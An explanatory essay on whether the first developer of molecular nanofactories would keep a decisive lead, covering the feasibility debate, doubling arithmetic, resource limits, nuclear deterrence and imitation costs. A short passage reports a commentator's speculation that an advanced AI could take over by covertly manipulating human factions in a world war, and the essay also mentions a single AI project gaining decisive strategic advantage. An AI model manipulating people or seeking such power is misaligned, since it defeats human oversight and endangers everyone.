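# Does the first to build a transformative technology stay ahead? Lead times, latecomers and crash programmes

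## What does it mean to have a lead in a transformative technology?

Whoever first builds a transformative technology, one that could change the balance of military and economic power within years, may keep its lead, lose it to richer rivals, or use it before they catch up. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, describes a scenario in which a government-funded laboratory in Japan builds the first machine for assembling products molecule by molecule. A French laboratory soon follows with a somewhat different design, and the United States follows a year later with Department of Defense funding. An arms race develops, but the scenario ends without showing whether Japan benefited from its head start.

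Japan is the first mover in this story, the country or company that first has a working version of the technology. France and the United States are latecomers, developers that reach the same capability afterwards. A latecomer need not be weak, and the American effort starts last but has huge resources. Either kind of developer may launch a crash programme, which spends far more than usual to finish sooner. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs during the Second World War. Molecular assembly would also be a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. Japan's project begins as civilian research, but generals later become involved with the same machines, because military planners have to consider what a rival could do as well as what it intends to do.

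Who counts as first depends on the milestone. Researchers at IBM were moving single atoms with a microscope by about 1990, which put them ahead in moving atoms but gave them no lead in manufacturing anything that way. Measuring a lead therefore requires specifying one capability and comparing both parties on it.

### Molecular manufacturing

Writers on nanotechnology have argued about first movers in molecular manufacturing since the 1980s. Ordinary chemistry relies on random collisions to bring the reactive parts of mixed compounds together. Positional chemistry, also known as mechanosynthesis, uses a mechanical probe instead. Under computer control, the probe carries a reactive fragment to a chosen spot on a workpiece, presses it there until a bond forms, and pulls away. It then adds more fragments beside or on top of the first until it has built an object to an atomic plan.

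Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* describes his original scheme, in which vast fleets of "assemblers", programmable devices the size of molecules, would build a car or a spacecraft without human help. Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, instead described what was later called a nanofactory, a machine whose molecular tools are fixed in place, as on an assembly line, and join small parts into larger ones until they have made a full-sized product. He regards this version as better supported, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the subject around 2015 under the near-synonym "atomically precise manufacturing". Most of what is now called nanotechnology is different work. The American government's 2015 budget gave its nanotechnology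 initiative more than $1.5 billion, but Open Philanthropy knew of no focused effort to develop atomically precise manufacturing.

The performance Drexler projects in *Nanosystems* explains the strategic interest. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second, and a system of them would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. One device adding one atom per operation would take more than a trillion years to place them, so finishing in three hours would require about 5 × 10^15 devices working together.

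Self-copying is how the proposal gets that many. A nanofactory could make the parts of another nanofactory, and Drexler puts the time in which such a system could double the stock of production equipment at under 10,000 seconds as well. Thirty doublings turn one factory into about a billion, and at that rate they take three and a half days. Supplies of feedstock and energy, and the need to get rid of waste heat, would presumably impose a slower pace. (Copying inside a factory differs from the "grey goo" of popular fears, in which tiny machines consume the natural world in order to reproduce. Drexler holds that this could not happen by accident, and Open Philanthropy is highly uncertain whether anyone could make such machines at all.)

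A nanofactory would follow whichever design file its owner loaded. Proponents have long imagined surgical devices small enough to enter the bloodstream and destroy cancer cells. Such a device needs strong materials, tiny motors, sensors and an onboard computer, and so does a very small drone. Open Philanthropy guesses that the most worrying military products would include new types of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium, and notes that a factory able to print its own prototypes would also shorten the cycle from design to test. Drexler has suggested building nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products, with no weapons among them. That might work for machines sold to the public, but the restriction would not bind the state or company that designed it.

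### Is it feasible?

Nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, and there is no scientific consensus that anybody could. Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize, made the best-known objection in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom near it, which would take more manipulator "fingers" than there is room for (the "fat fingers" problem), and that an atom would often stick to the finger carrying it (the "sticky fingers" problem). He considered both problems fundamental. Drexler and several colleagues replied that many reactions have only two partners, one of which can sit on a surface while the other hangs from a single tool. They added that the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins, already builds molecules in a set order and has neither problem.

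The two men resumed the dispute in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley granted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he doubted that it could work outside water, and chemistry in water does not produce crystals of silicon or steel. Drexler answered that his machines would need neither enzymes nor solvent. In the last letter, Smalley maintained that pushing molecules together mechanically would mostly give the wrong product. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, has since said in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley misunderstood key aspects of the proposal and that Drexler chose his example system with care. But Moriarty has never accepted the further claim that the same schemes extend to practically all other materials.

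Institutions disagreed too. According to Open Philanthropy, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, though its few pages on them seem to concern the older assembler idea. Of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The other three expected it to take longer.

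Relevant experiments have begun to appear, mostly from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The company began as Nanofactory Corporation, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on Somewhereville, the website of one of the company's scientists. A scanning tunnelling microscope usually passes a sharp metal tip over a surface. The company's apparatus instead moves a flat silicon chip above scattered upright molecules, each of which is both a probe that images the chip and a tool that reacts with it.

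Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this arrangement to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero. They prepared two reactive sites on a hydrogen-coated surface and stripped a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule to expose its carbon pair. Then they set the voltage to zero and brought the two surfaces together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper at each attempt and taking an image each time, until the carbon pair transferred. This worked in 184 of 197 trials. Their largest pattern was an X of eighteen atoms, and their longest chain had four atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four placements, which had success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent. If failures are independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 70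 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent a step, a hundred steps would finish without a fault about once in a thousand tries.

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), dealt with removing atoms. On bare silicon, the same tool deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium atom in its core with carbon. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 trials, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, which is still very cold but much easier to maintain.

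These results count against Smalley's objection in its general form: a tool held a fragment, released it where the experimenters wanted it, and formed the intended bond with no water present. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes them as substantial support for Drexler, but acknowledges that the tools work one operation at a time and can perform only a few kinds of operation. Biostasis is a cryonics publication, and cryonicists, who freeze the dead in the hope of later repair, have an obvious interest in the answer. Moriarty's doubt about other materials remains, and eighteen atoms, placed two at a time, are a very long way from a kilogram. Outside confirmation also matters more than usual, because both papers are preprints from a single company, and Blue and colleagues declare patents and treat their underlying data as proprietary. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum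 Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported in September that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

The people Open Philanthropy consulted agreed that a sudden jump in dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer of the field, unless it came from a secret crash programme. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was. Without one, rivals would have some warning and could start their own programmes before the first mover had finished.

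### Lead time, capability gap and usable advantage

Lead time is the calendar time between when the first developer reaches a given capability and when the next one does. The capability gap is the difference in what the two can do at the same moment. Observers can only forecast lead time until the second developer reaches that capability, but they can measure the gap at any time if both developers give them access.

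A simple model connects the two. Suppose that some measure of capability, such as output per day or calculations per dollar, doubles every *d* months for both developers, and that the latecomer follows the same path *L* months behind. If the leader's capability was *C* at the start, then after *t* months the leader stands at *C* × 2^(*t*/*d*) and the latecomer at *C* × 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*). Dividing the first by the second removes both *C* and *t*:

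capability ratio = 2^(*L*/*d*)

The exponent is the number of times capability doubles during the lead. If capability doubles every 24 months, a 12-month lead contains half a doubling and makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 4,096 times as capable.

| Lead time | Doubling every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
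|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 36 months | 2.8 | 8 | 512 | about 69 billion |

The same formula can convert a capability ratio into a lead time. A latecomer with one-eighth of the leader's capability is three doublings behind, which means six years if capability doubles every two years and three months if it doubles every month. A very large gap in capability can therefore be a short lead in time, and estimating how soon a rival will reach the leader's current level requires the doubling time as well as the ratio.

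The model assumes a constant doubling time and a latecomer that stays a fixed number of months behind. If growth speeds up for both while the lead in months stays the same, the ratio widens. If the technology reaches a ceiling, the ratio shrinks towards one, however long the lead was. Most of the argument about first movers is over whether the latecomer does in fact stay the same distance behind.

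Even a very large ratio may be of no use to the leader. In the Foresight Institute's scenario, Japan's second-generation machines make small quantities of molecular devices, some of them useful even at $100 per molecule. At that price they can go into a few sensors and scientific instruments, but they are far too expensive for equipping an army. Japanese engineers have plans for machines that would bring the price below a trillionth of a dollar. That is an improvement by a factor of 10^14, or between 46 and 47 doublings, which would take nearly four years at one doubling a month and 93 years at one every two years. Twelve monthly doublings would be a 4,096-fold improvement and still leave the price above two cents a molecule. A twelve-month lead during this period could therefore put Japan thousands of times ahead and give it nothing to use against anyone. The same lead would matter much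 more at the end, when one side could make almost anything cheaply and the other could not yet.

Whether a lead gives a usable advantage depends on its size and on the stage of the technology's development at which it comes. The leader's products have to pass some practical threshold of performance and price, and the leader has to make and deploy enough of them before the lead runs out. A country with a year's lead in a weapon that takes eighteen months to field may gain very little from it.

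The most extreme kind of lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines this as superiority, technological or otherwise, great enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, and asks whether a single AI project could pull that far ahead of the rest. This is much harder than being first, or being able to defeat whoever is second, because the leader must be superior to everyone else at once, including any coalition they form. The term describes what the leader could do, so a state might have such an advantage and decline to use it. The definition doesn't specify a number of months or a multiple of capability. A lead of a few weeks could be enough if capability doubled every few days and the means of using it were already in place, while a lead of ten years might not be if rivals could still deter an attack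 with the weapons they already had.

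## Why might the first to build a nanofactory stay ahead for good?

Drexler argued in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* that the first state to build an assembler could quickly acquire a decisive military force. He was writing about free-standing assemblers, but the argument applies equally to nanofactories because it depends on how fast the machines can multiply.

A country that wants more warships today may need more shipyards, and it takes years to build them and train their workers. A country with self-copying machines could have them make more of themselves until it had enough, then switch them all to making weapons. It could remake its existing aircraft and missiles in stronger, lighter materials rather than having to invent new ones. Vandermolen (2006), an American naval officer, says in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* that carbon-based materials can be up to 60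 times as strong as steel. Mark Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper he wrote at the University of Maryland in the late 1990s, imagines guns that weigh less, carry more ammunition and fire self-guided bullets. Vandermolen took the first-mover danger seriously, but Gubrud doubted that anyone would get far enough ahead.

Drexler's remaining step is what he calls design-ahead, finishing a design before anyone has the machine that could build it. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* mentions Leonardo da Vinci's chain drives and ball bearings and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, which were workable in theory but needed more precisely machined parts than anyone could then make. Engineers who understood what a nanofactory would be able to do could likewise have a library of weapon designs ready on the day the first one worked. Moving from a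 prototype to mass production would also be quick. Vandermolen, citing the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, points out that the same process would make the prototype and the mass-produced version, so production could start as soon as the prototype was satisfactory.

These steps lead Drexler to conclude that the first state to make the breakthrough could build a decisive force with unprecedented speed, even if not overnight. Vandermolen agrees that such a state could easily overwhelm enemies that lacked the technology, and thinks the build-up might take weeks or months. Treder and Phoenix, who ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, write in *Small Machines, Big Choices* that the dangers include both worldwide oppressive government and a fast arms race leading to global war. Drexler therefore cared a great deal about who came first. According to Ed Regis, whom Anissimov quotes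 in *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, Drexler reasoned that if somebody was going to develop the technology anyway, it was crucial that the United States or another free democracy do so first.

Vandermolen expects the technology to give little or no advantage to whoever led the previous technological wave, so today's strongest country would not necessarily be the one to benefit. A decisive force would not by itself keep anyone ahead for good, because a lasting lead also depends on what happens when the second factory starts up.

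### The arithmetic of copying

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint the calculation Drexler used to introduce the idea in 1986. He supposed that a replicator would contain a billion atoms and could place a million atoms a second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. The original machine alone would make 36 copies in ten hours, but if every copy also made copies, the total would double 36 times and pass 68 billion. At that rate the replicators would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two days, so something has to stop the doubling well before then.

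Suppose, more cautiously, that a nanofactory takes a full day to copy itself and that its owner uses every copy to make more. After *t* days there are 2^*t* factories, which comes to 1,024 on day 10, about a million on day 20 and about a billion on day 30. A rival that gets its first factory working on day 30 is behind by a factor of about a billion after a month's delay, even if its factory is just as good.

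How far a rival falls behind depends on how many copying cycles it has missed. Gubrud observes that each lost generation of replicators would put a country at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in the size of its forces. He thinks a mature system might copy itself in fifteen minutes, in which case a rival would fall a billion-fold behind in seven and a half hours. Real development programmes are very unlikely to finish within hours of each other, or even within a month. If copying were this fast and nothing limited it, almost any first mover would have an overwhelming material lead for a time, even one that had won narrowly.

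### What stops the growth?

Energy would probably become a problem within weeks. Suppose that each factory weighs a kilogram and uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day to make its own weight in products. (A first-generation machine could easily need more.) On day 30, a billion factories would use nearly 11 billion kilowatt-hours a day, which is most of the electricity that the United States generates. Supplying that much with solar panels that average 40 watts per square metre around the clock would take about 11,000 square kilometres of them, an area the size of Jamaica. The factories could make the panels, but somebody would still have to find the land and install them. By day 49, the factories would need more energy each day than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth provides.

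Feedstock could run short earlier. Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also describes replicators that absorb what they need from a special chemical bath. If nanofactories can't make those chemicals themselves, they can multiply only as fast as ordinary chemical plants can supply the feedstock. Szabo notes in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that bacteria copy themselves quickly but depend on a surrounding food web for complicated ingredients, and that the simplest self-supporting organism may be the lichen, which reproduces slowly. He suspects a basic trade-off between speed and generality. If so, a machine able to live on whatever it finds would take longer to copy itself. Gubrud also expects early systems to be slow and to need special facilities and specialised feedstocks, although he thinks later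 ones could take raw materials directly from their surroundings.

Having more nanofactories does not speed up design. Vandermolen compares a nanotechnology economy to the software industry, where a word processor takes millions of hours to write and almost no effort to copy. A billion nanofactories can produce a billion drones from one file, but any fault in the guidance system will be in every drone. Finding the fault means flying the drones in realistic conditions, which takes as long with a billion factories as with a thousand. More factories would let engineers test many versions at once, though, so this limit is looser than the limit on energy.

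Design-ahead is meant to get this work done early, but engineers must correctly predict how a machine nobody has built will behave. The Ottawa researchers had to redesign their molecular tool after seeing how it behaved on bare silicon. Designers had also made less progress by 2004 than talk of ready-made arsenals might suggest. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler's *Nanosystems* offered several feasible solutions to each fundamental design problem but never chose among them, so it did not provide a design for any specific assembler. Design-ahead is also open to rivals, so one that is still a year from its first factory can spend that year designing weapons too.

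Once the leader hits one of these limits, the ratio of its factories to the rival's starts to fall. Suppose each country has enough energy and material for about a billion factories. The leader reaches that number on day 30 and stops, while the rival keeps doubling.

| Day | Leader's factories | Rival's factories | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 billion | 1 | about 1 billion to 1 |
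| 40 | about 1 billion | 1,024 | about 1 million to 1 |
| 50 | about 1 billion | about 1 million | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 60 | about 1 billion | about 1 billion | 1 to 1 |

The rival draws level thirty days after the leader stopped growing, which is the same thirty days by which it was late. The billion-fold advantage did not give the leader any extra time. If the rival has twice the resources, it overtakes the leader on day 61 and ends up with twice as many factories. If it has half, it stops on day 59 and stays at half. In general, when both sides have reached their limits,

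final ratio = (leader's resources × leader's efficiency) / (rival's resources × rival's efficiency)

where efficiency means the useful output that each side gets from the same energy and material. The date on which each side began does not appear in the formula. A leader that continues to improve its designs faster may keep an advantage in efficiency, but this is likely to be a much smaller multiple than the one produced by counting doublings.

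Gubrud also expects the build-up to slow only when each competitor has begun to use up the available matter and energy, perhaps within hours for mature systems. He says most nations have enough natural resources for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. A medium-sized country could therefore end up well behind a large one and still be extremely dangerous.

### How could a temporary lead become permanent?

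The leader would have to use those thirty days, or however long its lead lasted, to change the final ratio or prevent the rival from reaching it. The most direct way would be to destroy or seize the rival's laboratories and weapons. Gubrud thinks the first country to reach advanced nanotechnology would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order that ruled out any future competitor.

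The leader could also expand its resources without attacking anyone. Gubrud expects nanofactories to make large-scale mining and construction practical in the oceans, in Antarctica and in space, where ownership is disputed or unsettled. A leader that occupied much of this territory while ahead would raise the limit on its own growth and lower everyone else's. Its early start would then still matter after both sides had stopped doubling, because it would have more resources. Others might not accept this, however. Gubrud considers competition over such resources the issue most likely to cause serious hostility, even between democracies.

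Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about AI, proposed a different kind of conversion in his 2008 post *Total Nano Domination*, from a lead in one technology to a lead in another. According to a summary reposted by MinibearRex (2012), a small advantage in nanotechnology might not be enough to take over the world, but a developer who used it to make a major advance in robots could become extraordinarily powerful very quickly. This would work if the second technology had a much higher ceiling than the first, or if a lead in it was harder to close. Otherwise the rival could follow the same route a month later.

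The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology proposed to keep control by sharing the benefits. As Vandermolen describes the plan, a closely guarded crash programme would develop a nanofactory before any competitor could, then distribute versions with built-in limits on what they could make around the world, starting with the poorest regions. These would be the only approved factories, and they would destroy themselves if anyone tried to open them. Countries already receiving the products would have less reason to develop the technology themselves.

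Vandermolen likes much of this but wants an international organisation to run it, partly because he fears that a purely American programme would fall behind others that drew on scientists everywhere. He also admits that some groups would hide their own projects and that every hacker in the world would try to break into the factories. One successful break-in could release the manufacturing technology to everyone. He thinks that if no agreement existed before the breakthrough, the leader would be reluctant to accept one afterwards that reduced its lead.

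A company would find it harder than a state to stay ahead. *Corporate Cornucopia*, an essay on commercial development, argues that a pioneering firm would struggle to capture the value it created, partly because duplication is easy and the technology has military significance. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised a similar difficulty about AI companies in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* hosted by KatjaGrace (2014). Another participant had argued that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the whole economy if it could match the parts that mattered, such as the main armies. Christiano replied that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become 1,000 times as productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought others were significantly more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than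 the firm was to get away with taking everybody else's.

A nanofactory that doubles daily would grow a thousand-fold in ten days, so Christiano's first objection might not hold for long. His second is more serious, because the company would begin with one factory inside some government's territory, and soldiers could seize it.

### Could the leader use its advantage?

Gubrud doubts that anyone would obtain a decisive lead, mainly because nuclear weapons already exist. A country a billion-fold behind in nanofactories may still have hundreds of missiles, and one is enough to destroy a city. He expects nuclear arsenals to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology is very refined. The leader's advantage in nanofactories on day 30 of the model therefore may not decide the outcome. To attack safely, the leader would need products that could find and disable nearly every warhead, or intercept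 nearly everything the rival launched, and it would have to get them into position before the rival's own factories were running.

Gubrud accepts that this might eventually be possible. Self-copying factories could dig deep shelters for a whole population and build almost any number of interceptors. Devices the size of small insects might slip into an enemy's territory and quietly disable its weapons. Nuclear missile submarines survive today because the sea hides them, but enough tiny sensors in the water would make them impossible to conceal. He thinks an advanced nanotechnology power could probably disarm the United States, as it then was, without suffering retaliation.

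He replies that such scenarios require the victim to do nothing in response. A nuclear power that saw itself falling behind could build more warheads, hide them better and develop new ways of delivering them. By his figures, the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and stockpiles peaked in the mid-1980s at close to 50,000. He estimates that a country such as China or India could expand its arsenal to tens of thousands within a decade or so, and the United States to hundreds of thousands, using conventional technology alone. Radiation might also be particularly damaging to nanomachines.

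However, a decade is much longer than a build-up lasting weeks. The response would work only if the country began it years before the leader's first factory was running, so the country would need warning. Close observers would probably get that warning, as Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought, unless the leader ran a secret crash programme. Deterrence therefore looks strongest against a leader whose progress everyone can follow, and weakest against a secret project whose first products are already good enough to disable missiles. A project seems unlikely to achieve both secrecy and that degree of refinement, since refined products need testing and deployment on a scale that is hard to conceal.

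Gubrud also doubts that politicians would risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal. He thinks the leaders of a democracy would recoil from starting a war with a large and resourceful power that had done nothing immediate to provoke them, even if it had no nuclear weapons left. The United States, after all, did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when it alone had atomic bombs. This is a problem for anyone who, like Drexler, hopes a democracy will be first and keep the technology out of worse hands, because a democracy would find it hardest to make its lead permanent by force. The objection is much less reassuring if a dictatorship is first, or if the breakthrough comes in the middle of a war.

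Gubrud also objects that people who imagine future wars tend to assume their own weapons will work perfectly while the enemy behaves as expected, takes no simple precautions and never matches the technology. American planners drew great confidence from the one-sided victory over Iraq in 1991, won with precision weapons, stealth aircraft and night vision. But the war gave little evidence of how the same weapons would perform against an equal, because Iraq was outnumbered, a generation behind in technology and without allies.

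This is a good criticism of planners who assume superiority without explaining where it comes from, but Drexler did offer an explanation. If replication continued at the calculated rate for even a few weeks, the first mover might have a larger material advantage over every other country than the United States had over Iraq. Gubrud's answer depends on his forecast that several countries will develop and apply the technology "more or less simultaneously", because rivals will be hurrying to catch up. He may well be right, but programmes six months apart could still count as more or less simultaneous. With machines that double daily, the leader could reach its resource limits in about a month and have the other five to act alone. The others' main protection during those months would be their existing weapons, the leader's reluctance to fight, and the time needed to turn a great many factories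 into working forces.

### The Spanish conquests

The most frequently cited historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century. Joshua Fox, a participant in the same reading group, cited it as a case of a decisive strategic advantage. He wrote that a few hundred men with better technology conquered a large empire without resupply or reinforcement from the Old World, and that luck was an unlikely explanation because both Cortés and Pizarro managed it.

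Others in KatjaGrace's discussion disputed how much of this was due to technology. One pointed out that the Spaniards seized or killed the opposing leaders and carried diseases to which they, unlike the local people, were immune. Another said that far more than a few hundred people did the fighting, because rebels and malcontents joined the Spaniards in large numbers, wrongly expecting to gain from the victory. Fox agreed that the epidemics were accidental, but thought that hostage-taking and alliances belonged in the comparison because they were among the methods by which a small force had won.

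Daniel Kokotajlo, writing in the thread several years later, argued that an advanced AI would also have local help. Its takeover, he wrote, might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them or manipulating events from behind the scenes, and somehow in charge when the fighting ended. A country with the only nanofactories could presumably recruit allies too, by offering them weapons or goods that nobody else could make.

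Kokotajlo's reply shows that the Spaniards can count as conquerors even though they had allies, but it weakens the example as support for Drexler's argument. If the outcome depended on disease, captured rulers and local revolts, we can't learn from it how large a technological lead has to be to be decisive, since nobody knows how the Spaniards would have done with their steel and horses alone. The second conquest adds less than Fox supposed, because European diseases and internal divisions weakened both empires. Neither empire could strike back at Spain, whereas a first mover in nanotechnology would have to deal with several countries that could destroy its cities within the hour. The Aztecs and Incas also knew nothing about Spain until the Spaniards arrived. A modern nuclear state would probably know who its rival was and roughly what that rival was trying to build, and could start preparing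 years before the first nanofactory worked.

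## How could latecomers with greater resources catch up?

A government that doesn't know whether a nanofactory can work has good reason to spend its money on something else. Once another country has built one, most of that doubt disappears. The latecomer can also avoid some of the pioneer's mistakes, and if its economy is larger, it can put more people on the problem than the pioneer did. The scenario in *Unbounding the Future* in which Japan comes first illustrates several of these advantages.

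### Japan, France and the United States

In the story, Japan leads because it has invested in long-range civilian research since the late 1980s, while American companies have concentrated on quarterly results. Europe is strong in chemistry and starts out ahead of the United States. Europe and the United States have grown more hostile towards Japan. The Japanese laboratory invites no foreign researchers and announces impressive results without disclosing its methods.

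In the Foresight Institute's account, this secrecy "scarcely delays" the spread of the basic technology. After the first demonstration, even the most short-sighted funding agencies support projects with the same goal. The French laboratory, which has already started work, soon succeeds, and the Americans follow a year later. Europe is then behind Japan but ahead of the United States, whose huge resources and software expertise help it pick up speed. Other countries make steady progress but cannot match these three.

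Military planners on all sides run war games and keep finding ways a power with better technology could safely strike first. Defences look possible in principle, but it seems they could not be built in time. The story stops with arms negotiations and weapons development advancing at about the same pace, and the United States still in third place.

This is fiction, so it shows only what its writers found plausible. They assumed that a rich country could follow within a year or so, but did not work out why it would take one year rather than five. They did distinguish copying from independent work. The French team uses different principles and began before Japan's announcement, so even perfect secrecy about the Japanese design would have done little to stop it.

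### What the first success gives away

Japan's announcement may have helped its rivals more than a leaked drawing would have. A ministry might value an assembler at $100 billion and expect a development programme to cost $20 billion. If it gives the programme a 10 per cent chance of working, the expected return is $10 billion, which is less than the cost. If a foreign demonstration raises that chance to 80 per cent, the expected return rises to $80 billion. The ministry then has a strong case for funding the programme, even though it still doesn't know how the foreign machine works.

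Latecomers also have fewer options to test once the pioneer has shown what works. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) repeats the story that Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for his electric lamp's filament before settling on a carbonised one. Anyone who bought the lamp could start with carbon. In 1942 the American atomic bomb programme was backing five ways to produce bomb material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. Officials changed their minds several times about which looked best, and they took four into production. A country that knew which methods had worked could have begun with one or two.

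Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that legally imitating a new product cost, on average, about 65 per cent as much as developing it and took about 70 per cent as long. He and his colleagues studied 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms, measuring cost and time from the first research to the launch.

Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator had taken. For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than the original work, often because outsiders could not easily acquire the know-how the innovator had gained from making similar products. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the products, so the researchers relied on the innovating firm's estimates. The products were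 also all commercial, made by firms that stayed within the law. A state can steal as well, as the Soviet Union did from the American bomb programme, and might save more time and money.

Knowledge also spreads through people and goods. An engineer who changes employers remembers which ideas failed. A firm that has built a special microscope for one laboratory can build another for a competing laboratory. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud expects countries in a nanotechnology arms race to try to capture and analyse each other's hardware. A captured drone might show what a nanofactory can make but reveal very little about the tool that placed its atoms. An AI model can reveal more, because a competitor can train another model on its answers.

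Companies spread some technology deliberately. Mansfield reports that about 27 per cent of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries in 1960–68 were less than five years old, compared with about 75 per cent in 1969–78. A government could forbid transfers of technology with military uses, though it would have to recognise those uses in time.

A latecomer needs its own researchers to benefit from any of this. Mansfield found that countries that spend a lot on research in an industry tend to start making a new product relatively early, even when somebody else invented it. He argues that research helps them understand and respond to outside developments. Money alone would therefore be less useful to a country that had ignored molecular manufacturing until the announcement, because it would first have to find or train people who could understand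 what Japan had done.

### Cheaper tools

In another scenario from the same chapter, governments try to suppress nanotechnology and drive it underground. The Foresight Institute thinks suppression would fail because the field depends mainly on tools that are already widespread. By the 1980s, someone had built a scanning tunnelling microscope for an American high school science fair, and thousands of chemists knew how to make new molecules. Nuclear weapons spread from one country to two in 49 months, even though every bomb needed large quantities of exotic material.

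A pioneer often has to invent its instruments, and a latecomer who starts five years later may be able to buy better ones. Changes in supporting technology can even revive a method that the pioneer abandoned. American officials cancelled their centrifuge plant for enriching uranium in November 1942 after the method proved too difficult, but centrifuges later became the preferred method of low-income countries, as Scherer notes.

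### Why a few years' head start is expensive

Gubrud argues that the cost of developing molecular manufacturing is probably "a steep function of its earliness", so the United States would have to spend a very large amount to gain a few years' lead over its closest rivals. For the same reason, he says, countries that couldn't afford a Manhattan Project might not be far behind those that could.

He gives no figures, but a made-up example shows why the second claim follows from the first. Suppose that finishing in 2040 would cost $80 billion, and that better tools halve the cost for every two years a country is willing to wait. The price is then $40 billion for 2042 and $20 billion for 2044. A country that spends $80 billion beats one that spends $20 billion by four years. In general, if the cost halves every *h* years,

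lead bought = *h* × log₂(leader's budget / rival's budget)

If costs halve every year, the same fourfold difference in spending saves only two years. A given amount of extra spending saves less time when costs fall faster.

A crash programme is also expensive because its developers fund some approaches without waiting to see whether others work. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, imagines a developer with many possible approaches, each with a small chance of working. A developer in a hurry tries them all at once, and so pays for many that would have been unnecessary if the developer had tried a few at a time and stopped at the first success.

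A developer might have sixty possible approaches, each costing $1,000 and having a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one will work is about 95 per cent, whatever the schedule. By Scherer's formula, the expected cost is about $24,000 if the developer spreads the approaches evenly over six periods, $36,000 over two, and $60,000 if it runs them all in one. Cutting the schedule from six periods to two adds about $13,000, and cutting it from two to one adds almost $24,000 more.

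General Bernard Schriever, who headed the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, did not accept that speed costs money. He insisted to Scherer and others in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer took him to be thinking of overheads, which mount up when a project drags on. Both views could be right about different programmes. A badly underfunded programme might save money by going faster, while one that already had all the good people it could find would pay heavily for each month it saved. Gubrud's argument concerns a country that "decides to pull out all the stops", and at that point extra speed is expensive.

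The pioneer may also have to pay more for speed than its followers. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, an analysis of twenty projects to set up factories abroad using American technology, found that costs were more sensitive to haste when nobody had commercialised the technology before. But costs were also more sensitive to haste in large projects, so a latecomer that tried to catch up through one very large programme would lose some of this advantage.

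Gubrud expects nanotechnology to develop without urgency for a long time. Without a threat as compelling as the one that prompted the American atomic bomb project, he thinks sceptics will prevail and the technology will have to support itself with useful products. The resulting industry would probably grow up in several countries at once. If assemblers could then be built with, say, five years of effort, he expects the United States, Japan and Europe to lead a race that Russia, China, India, Israel and others would join.

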